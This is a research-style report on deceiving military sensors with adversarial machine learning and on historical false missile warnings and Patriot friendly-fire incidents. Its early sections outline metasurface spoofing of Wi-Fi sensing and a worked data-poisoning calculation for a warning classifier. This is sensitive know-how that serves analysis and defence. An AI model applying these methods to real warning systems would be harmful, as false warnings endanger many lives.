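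The researchers measured real signals with two small commercial radars, then simulated attacks on ten image-forming algorithms. They did not attempt a complete physical attack because affordable hardware could not synchronise the two radars closely enough. The simulated attacker knew almost everything about the scanner and could conceal or alter targets with moderate power. The deep-learning algorithms resisted the attacks better than the classical ones. This suggests that replacing older software with machine learning does not always make a sensor easier to deceive, at least when the attack targets image formation rather than classification.

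The clearest recent demonstration is an attack on Wi-Fi sensing. A person who moves or breathes in a room changes how radio signals reflect around it, and software can use those changes to recognise what the person is doing. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors that a computer can switch individually, to make such software report activity that was not taking place.

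The attacker starts with a recording of a genuine event, such as someone walking. Because the panel has far too many settings to try them all, the attacker trains a neural network to predict how each one would change the received signal. They then use gradients to find a sequence of settings that reproduces the recording, and run that sequence in a room where nothing is moving. In one test, the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver and used a separate antenna to estimate what the receiver would pick up. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the fakes to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance. In another test, on ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, the team listened to signal reports that the devices send unencrypted and used them to deceive three published methods for measuring breathing.

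Kortz and colleagues distinguish these "physical deepfakes" from adversarial examples. An adversarial example stays close to the data from the real scene and exploits a flaw in the model, so a better model might resist it. A perfect physical deepfake reproduces the data that the false event would have produced, so even a flawless classifier would accept it. The defender could expose it only with information from another source. In practice the copies were imperfect, since 42% of the fakes in the antenna test did not produce the intended answer.

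In this physical experiment, a sensor reported an invented event, so it supports the idea that an attacker could cause a false warning better than any of the hiding attacks do. But the conditions were very different from those of missile warning, because the attacker could put a panel in the room, inspect the equipment and record a genuine event beforehand. An attacker targeting a long-range radar would need to know how an approaching warhead appears to that particular radar, and would then face the same problem of direction as a repeater.

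### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning changes the model, so the attacker does not have to alter the input when the false warning occurs. In the earlier threshold example, harmless flashes scored 0 on average and launches scored 4. A simple classifier with a threshold halfway between them, at 2, would report 2,275 of 100,000 harmless flashes as launches.

Suppose the training archive holds 100 launches, and an attacker adds 25 records with a score of 0 and the label "launch". The average for launches falls to 3.2, the line moves to 1.6, and false positives rise to about 5,480. To move the line equally far by poisoning the harmless category, the attacker would have to add about 25,000 records with a score of −4 to an archive of 100,000 harmless flashes. Poisoning the rarer category takes a thousandth as many records. But people are also likely to know the rare records well, and at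 five or six real events a month, 25 extra launches would amount to more than four months of entries.

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, compared the strength of poisoning and adversarial examples in experiments on simulated clusters of points. It used simple classifiers, including one that draws a straight line between two groups, much as in the example above. Such experiments can show how the two attacks work in principle, but not whether an adversary could get false records past the people who maintain a warning system's archive, which is the main obstacle to poisoning it.

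### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with correct labels to a model's training data so that the model learns to classify them properly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, recommends it to NATO along with human oversight but gives no measurements. *PBCAT* (2025) develops a version meant to help object detectors resist patches and printed clothing. RAND's retraining against radar reflectors used the same approach and recovered 24 of the 25 points the model had lost.

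That result is encouraging but narrow. The retrained model was tested against the same attack it had trained on, with reflectors in the centre of each vehicle. RAND did not report its score on vehicles without reflectors, so it is unknown whether retraining made the model worse at recognising them. The test also did not let an attacker respond by moving the reflectors. In simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, reflectors in calculated positions succeeded about nine times as often as those placed at random, which suggests that an attacker who adapted could make the attack more effective against the retrained model.

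Other defences alter or inspect the input before the model classifies it. *DisPatch* uses an image-generating model to disarm patches, and *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) proposes another input-based defence. RAND tried shuffling an image's pixels in a way that the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%, because the network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A missile-warning service would probably not accept this loss, because some of the extra errors could be missed launches.

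Random changes to the input are a weaker defence if the attacker expects them. Xing and colleagues took 256 altered signals that fooled a model and applied a range of time shifts and phase rotations. All of them still fooled it, because the researchers had allowed for such distortions when calculating the alterations. The researchers were imitating the effects of transmission rather than testing a defence, but an attacker could prepare for deliberate distortion in the same way.

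Keeping spare models can reduce accuracy under attack. RAND considered dividing the training data among several models, so that a defender who learned that one had been stolen could replace it with another. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under a black-box attack was between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Combining models of different designs may be more useful, since the attack by Xing and colleagues transferred less well between dissimilar networks. However, 43% of the attacks succeeded even with the combination of network types where they transferred least well.

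RAND expected that fusing data from different kinds of sensors would defeat most adversarial attacks, because a printed patch would not affect a radar. RAND did not measure this, and *CDUPatch* has since shown that one patch can deceive two kinds of camera.

People can catch some software mistakes that no person would make, such as classifying a turtle as a rifle, but this is harder when they cannot easily read the data. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find radar images hard to interpret, so users are likely to depend on the software, and an attacker has less need to make the alterations subtle.

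A red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find their faults, could test all these defences against an attacker who adapts. RAND recommended that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks to find out which work in practice. Strom describes a partnership between DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to make AI more secure. Neither source gives a measured reduction in successful attacks.

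RAND placed more hope in defenders recovering quickly. It estimated that, after noticing an attack, they would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install a software update. An attacker who hides vehicles has to succeed day after day, so a countermeasure within a week is valuable. But a false missile warning could do its damage within half an hour, and retraining the model afterwards would only protect against later false warnings.

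## False missile warnings from 1960 to 2020

Accidents have caused many false missile warnings. Records show how crews recognised the errors and what the armed forces did before then. In the table below, natural phenomena caused the alarms of 1960 and 1983. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in American computers, and in 1995 and 2020 sensors detected real rockets that people misjudged.

| Incident | What the screens showed | Forces that moved | Time to resolve | What exposed the error |
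|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 5 October 1960 | The highest level of alarm | None recorded | Not recorded | The computers predicted no impacts |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A full-scale attack, about 1,400 missiles | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles at one command post | Bomber crews started engines; one airborne command post took off | 33 minutes | Silent sensors, and different numbers at different command posts |
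| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Five launches from the United States | None known | Probably under ten minutes | An officer judged five missiles too few for a real attack |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | One unidentified ballistic missile | None known | Probably under ten minutes | The rocket flew away from Russia |
| Ramstein, December 2020 | A missile launch in or near Europe | None reported | Not public | Officers identified a training launch |

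### The moon over Thule

The American radar at Thule, Greenland, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radar chain, began limited operation on 1 October 1960. Four days later it detected the rising moon, and the alarm at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado went to level five, the highest level at the time. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, gives the fullest official account of the incident.

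The radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and computers would calculate its path and target from the two crossings. The moon crossed both beams too, but it took 20 minutes to get from one to the other, while a missile would have taken only a minute or two. The computers also predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

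An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile at the edge of the radar's range takes about 0.03 seconds. The radar had sent many more pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived. It presumably matched the echo to one of these, which would have made the moon seem as close as a missile.

*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more dramatic version, in which the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Ray gives no percentage and doesn't describe any movement of bombers or fighters. Both accounts could be right if the percentage was an automatic rating that the staff overruled.

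Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Some came from electrical interference caused by passing vehicles and by the signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both beams, at Thule and at a second site in Alaska, until engineers installed a filter in July 1961. The original plans included tracking radars that would have reduced false alarms by following individual objects, but budget limits kept them out of the first version of the Thule site.

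The signal generator case is the closest of these to spoofing. Small transmitters near the antennas accidentally made a working missile-warning system report threats. The false reports appeared in only one beam, and NORAD's staff did not overreact to them. A deliberate spoofer would also have had to fake a crossing in a second beam at the right moment, with a plausible impact point. The Air Force was already worried about enemy interference. After tests in the summer of 1961, it installed three quick defences against jamming for $160,000 and asked for tens of millions of dollars for permanent ones.

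A later false alarm passed the check that had ruled out the moon, because it included a predicted impact. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Under the rules, the duty officer should have added Brzezinski and the defence secretary to the call, but he held off after considering it. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes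 he thought were left.

### Sunlight and Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a bunker south of Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed what the satellite probably detected.

The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Soviet engineers had chosen this angle so that sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through enough air to absorb most of it. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds also had less air above them to absorb the light. Under these conditions, the infrared sensor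 would have received a glare as bright as rocket exhaust, and each new patch of cloud that caught the sun would have looked like another launch.

This explanation is well informed but unproven, since Forden and colleagues could only infer that there were high clouds over Malmstrom that day.

The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to validate the warning. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also knew that the satellites were new and little tested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for faults in equipment that the military had rushed into service.

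Popular accounts, including Messmer's, say Petrov saved the world. He made the right judgement under pressure, and a wrong one could have had serious consequences. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that a validated warning could have led to a preliminary command, preparing the chain of command to pass on a launch order.

But a preliminary command would not have launched anything. The main early-warning centre, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood between Petrov and a decision to retaliate, and they had other evidence. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads with up to 15 minutes of flight remaining, and they would have detected none. Soviet leaders would probably also have waited for signs of nuclear explosions on their own territory. On the other hand, the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled people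 there calling him for information. If so, his verdict mattered because his superiors had already received the alarm and needed someone to interpret it. He removed one serious danger early, but he was probably not the only person who could have prevented a war.

Forden and colleagues report that the following year the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite over the Atlantic to watching the same missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Because both satellites detected infrared light, the second added protection against reflections but less protection overall than a different kind of sensor would have.

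Petrov's argument rested on his knowledge of strategy, which the sensor data could not have supplied. An adversary could exploit the same argument by opening a real attack with a few missiles, or by faking several hundred. Imitating the reflection would be much harder because nobody can position the sun and clouds. But the alignment is predictable, so an adversary could in principle time another deception to coincide with it. A natural false alarm might then seem to confirm a planted radar track or intelligence report.

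### Exercise data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an attack far more convincing than Petrov's five missiles. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The attack looked real because it was a simulation designed to look that way. Software was simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's new computers, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display.

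NORAD's system automatically passed the warning to other command centres, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These centres also received some satellite and radar data directly. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded to Carter a report in which the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained how much the direct data had helped. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed in less than a minute that the sensors did not support the warning. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

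According to Brown's report, the false data reached NORAD's display while the direct channels from the sensors showed nothing. This weakens the thought experiment in which an AI system mistakes the exercise for an attack. Software could have found the contradiction by comparing the two, but only if it received the direct sensor data as well as NORAD's processed data.

Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Some forces had already moved by then. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

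Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. He reported this the same month, but he also had a reason to reassure the president. Missile crews may have received the warning and prepared themselves without being ordered to raise their alert level, which would reconcile most of the accounts.

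The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message five days after the alarm, warning that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the American reaction or Brezhnev had only read about it in the press. The press account that someone had loaded the wrong tape was too simple, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and engineers could not reproduce it exactly.

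Before the false warning of November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for software tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force built a test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain for $16 million. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the centre should prevent the same error, because developers would no longer test software on the live system.

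### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test its communication lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In late May and early June 1980, a communications device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the fault to a single integrated circuit.

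The first sign came on 28 May, when screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Screens at the Pentagon's alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody raised an alert.

The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines within two minutes of the first false report. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's screens also began to show 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed.

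The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, explains why NORAD's own display stayed blank. The display received its data by a route that bypassed the faulty device, so NORAD did not know what it was telling everybody else. Hart and Goldwater found that crews disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers.

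All the command posts were convinced that the data were false, but the response continued to grow. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the level below the one that brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to end the incident and ensure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command cancelled its own alert a minute later.

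NORAD installed software to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. On 6 June the error recurred, and the software failed to stop it. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 missiles, those at the Pentagon showed six, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that officers kept this alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference and that the president's command aircraft did not move. The alert at Strategic Air Command still lasted 17 minutes.

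The changes afterwards were more thorough than the first attempt:

- NORAD replaced the line-check messages with ones that contained no missile counts, and added error checks that traced each warning through the system.
- It installed a display showing what it was sending to the other command posts.
- Strategic Air Command stopped alerting its crews at any sign of attack. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper, says that it would now wait for NORAD to report medium or high confidence, or for direct sensor data.

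This explanation is incomplete, because a device that only replaces zeros with twos can produce 200 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles shown on 28 May or the six shown on 6 June. Brown later wrote to Carter that engineers could not make the suspected 46-cent chip fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark.

An adversary would need access to the network to imitate either the exercise data or the faulty chip. An intruder could produce a more convincing false warning than the chip did by choosing plausible numbers and sending the same ones to every command post. This would remove two of the three reasons crews were suspicious in June 1980. The third was that satellites and radars had detected no attack. To remove that reason too, the intruder would have to falsify the data these sensors sent directly to each centre, which means breaking into several systems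 at once.

How dangerous these alarms were depends partly on what else could have gone wrong. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war. Crews had started the bombers' engines to save the aircraft from being destroyed on the ground, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defence Secretary Brown advised President Carter to tell the public that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. GAO was more concerned, telling Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

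The political scientist Scott Sagan made the strongest case against Brown's confidence. He argued that a Soviet missile test at the same time, or a serious crisis with Moscow, might have led officers to launch bombers or do something worse. People recognised the June alarms as false within two or three minutes, which supports Brown's claim that they would recognise a crude error. The alarms do not show that officers would have been as quick if real launches had been under way, or that Soviet officers would have ignored American bombers taking off. When reporters asked at the time whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, an unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good.

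### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later defence secretary, retold a story he had heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before telling the president and told Odom to check that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

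Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false warning, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account uses that date. Kimball dates the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour of the call better, since that alarm ran from about 2:26 to just before 3 a.m. A device that replaced zeros with twos could also explain the figure of 2,200 missiles, although the published chronologies of that night do not include it. Odom wrote after the June alarm that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". June therefore seems more likely, but Gates was recalling what Brzezinski remembered. One of them may have combined two incidents, or even three, as Odom had received his own call about the falling rocket body in October 1979.

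If the call did take place in June, it shows that the alarm reached the White House faster than the doubts about it, a weakness that the official reports play down. Duty officers suspected an error within minutes, yet the president's adviser was still preparing to tell him about an all-out attack.

### Real rockets

In the third group of incidents, the sensors correctly detected a rocket, and people had to work out where it was going and why somebody had launched it.

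Predicting where a missile will land is hardest early in its flight, when a few measurements are consistent with many possible paths. Warning software therefore calculates a threat fan, the area where the missile could land, which narrows as more data arrive. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Launches from there were not unusual, but the fan for one of the missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, and officers called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that duty officers dismissed most Soviet tests quickly because of their direction, but that a few stayed ambiguous long enough for Strategic Air Command to take precautions.

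On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket for a ballistic missile climbing from a region where American submarines might operate. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up the chain of command until the rocket's path showed that it was no threat to Russia. The governments later revised their procedures for announcing such launches.

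Petrov's reasoning would have been less reassuring here, because although one missile is too few to destroy Russia's nuclear forces, a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind radars and disrupt communications ahead of a larger attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that officers in three of the four alarms it examines, from 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, dismissed the warning when satellites showed no massive attack. But Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches. The absence of a satellite detection was therefore good evidence against an all-out strike but weak evidence against a single missile.

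Forden and colleagues count the 1995 alarm among the false alarms that nearly caused nuclear war. The main support for this view is President Boris Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. If this is true, the warning reached the one person who could authorise retaliation, which neither American alarm did. But the briefcase is a communications device, and Yeltsin could have used it to consult his commanders without ordering anything. He was also under heavy criticism for the war in Chechnya and had a reason to appear in command.

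No public evidence shows that Russian missile or bomber forces prepared to launch during the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident. There was no crisis with the United States at the time, and the rocket's trajectory showed within minutes that the warning was false. It is fair to call the Russian response the most senior known response to a false missile warning, but the evidence does not support the claim that the incident nearly caused nuclear war. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) still treats a misinterpreted warning as one of the serious risks of the Russian and American arsenals. The same launch during a crisis would have been much harder to dismiss.

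The most recent case, in December 2020, is also the least documented. The command post at Ramstein, the main American air base in Germany, received an automatic alert of a "real-world missile launch in the European theater" and warned people on the base and in the surrounding military community so that they could take precautions. The launch turned out to be part of a training exercise. The War Zone's *Ramstein Air Base In Germany Experiences Potential Incoming Missile Scare* reproduces the base's message, which does not specify which sensor detected the launch, who launched the missile or how long the scare lasted.

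A Russian submarine in the Pacific had launched four ballistic missiles that day towards a test range in Russia's north-west, roughly in the direction of Europe. The launches may have caused the alert, but The War Zone could not confirm this and noted that an allied exercise was another possible cause. States usually announce such launches or reveal them through other signs. No public account mentions a change in procedure afterwards.

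Of the three groups, this is the easiest for a state to imitate. The state would need to launch a real missile on an ambiguous course, but it would not have to deceive any sensors. Satellites and radars would both detect the missile correctly, so even a perfect classifier would report it. However, the launching state would find it hard to hide its responsibility and could not be sure that the other side would wait for the range of possible courses to narrow. A third party without submarines or long-range rockets could hardly use this method. It might instead try to intercept or falsify the advance notice of another party's launch, because a routine test can cause an alarm when the notice fails to arrive, as happened in 1995.

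### Limits of the historical record

None of the six incidents is a known case of deception, and none involved modern machine learning. The Soviet satellites and NORAD's computers used rules that engineers had written. The incidents therefore show how people and procedures respond to false data, but not how often a machine-learning model would produce false warnings.

The public cases are also a poor sample. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became known only when Brown's memo to Carter was declassified decades later, and it was 2022 before the National Security Archive published Odom's memo about the falling rocket body. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of these events before June 1980. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer,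 wrote that failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. The American record is still by far the best. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet alarm of 1983 comes from Petrov and from calculations made years later, and China has no comparable public record.

The number of serious cases is small, and none of the well-documented ones happened during a severe crisis. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who had dealt so well with erroneous data could have handled a real attack that followed it, a question that bears directly on deception. Brown had the same worry and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

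The lack of any known deception is weaker evidence that none occurred than it appears, because a successful deceiver would want the victim to blame a fault. Nothing suggests that anyone interfered with NORAD in 1979 or 1980, and a test in progress in 1979 and a suspect chip in 1980 are much better explanations. But investigators could not fully reproduce either failure, even with access to the equipment. If an intruder had caused a brief false warning in those years and left no trace, NORAD might have counted it among the two or three random failures it expected every year.

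## Air-defence errors, bird alarms and an AI-written report, 2003 to 2026

None of the known false missile warnings between 1960 and 2020 led anyone to fire a weapon. Air-defence crews have less time to decide and more freedom to shoot, and some of their errors have been fatal. In Iraq in 2003, American crews mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and killed three airmen.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

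Patriot has been in service with the US Army since the early 1980s and is its main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. A battery's radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies each one by applying engineer-written rules to its flight path and other characteristics. In Iraq the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

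In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically replies with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

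The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the board identified eight contributory factors. Most of them were checks that should have protected the aircraft:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
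| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes that coalition aircraft were using |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The crew's judgement | Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms |
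| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

Several of these checks could have saved the aircraft on their own. The board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

The missing IFF reply seems to have counted against the Tornado twice. The computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply. When the crew then queried the track themselves, they repeated a test the aircraft had already failed, so they learned almost nothing new from the silence. An enemy who jammed IFF replies could in principle produce the same silence from every friendly aircraft in the area without imitating a missile.

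US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and that investigators found no negligence. Five of the eight factors on the British list concern the Patriot system and its crew. Each country's account puts more weight on the other's equipment, but the British account is more useful because it explains why a single broken transponder was enough to cause the shootdown.

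On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Investigators found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified his aircraft as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain why the batteries made the mistake. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the summary was released more than 20 months after the shootdown.

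The Patriot system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. This error is harder to explain than the one involving the Tornado, because a jet in level flight does not move much like a ballistic missile. The usual explanation is that the radars of neighbouring batteries interfered with one another and produced a false missile track. If so, the agreement between the two batteries did little to confirm the track, since each may have contributed to the other's error. Even without interference, two radars of the same type running the same software are likely to make the same mistakes.

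### The arithmetic of 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Crews fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly destroyed eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

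Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. A decision to fire therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 20,000, about 20 times that of either sensor in the invented satellite and radar example. Yet two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, because friendly aircraft were far more common than missiles.

This figure is rough. It makes the system look more accurate than it was, because many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery, but several batteries could also observe the same aircraft, and the board estimated that there were millions of opportunities for a mistake. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries, and this number contributed to the problem. MIT Technology Review reported that the board thought it was too many, a result of flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength.

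The board attributed part of the problem to a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war in Iraq. Its procedures were largely automatic, which makes sense when dozens of missiles arrive at once and people cannot keep up, but in Iraq missiles were rare and friendly aircraft were numerous. IFF had also performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

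### Why the crews trusted the computer

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007) described the laboratory's findings in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

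A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this in later software versions, and the information did not reach the crews' trainers. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the problem seem less urgent. Crews continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

Their training gave them little chance to learn otherwise. Hawley reports that crews practised the same fixed routines the Army tested them on, so they could be rated ready for combat without having dealt with a confusing situation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the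 skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against putting too much blame on the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. Over about 25 years, engineers had automated more and more of the system. The crew's job had changed from operating it to supervising it, but nobody had redesigned the training or procedures to match. To overrule the computer usefully, a crew needs to be told when it is likely to be wrong.

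The Patriot cases are evidence about people and automated classification, not about spoofing, because nobody deceived the radars. The software also followed programmed rules rather than rules learned from examples, and a Patriot crew can fire, whereas a missile-warning crew only reports a threat. But in each shootdown, a person had the authority to reject a false classification and decided not to. A deceiver would need people in the same position to accept a false track.

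### Friendly aircraft in 2024 and 2026

The Defense Science Board called for better IFF and better sharing of data between air-defence systems. Almost two decades later, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning from strikes in Yemen. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, Task & Purpose reported. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and another narrowly missed the second jet.

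Investigators found that the ship's data link had repeatedly dropped out and that its IFF had several faults. Some replies were out of date, and others did not match the ship's tracks. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. This confusion is worse than having no IFF, because a crew that knows its IFF is broken will not treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

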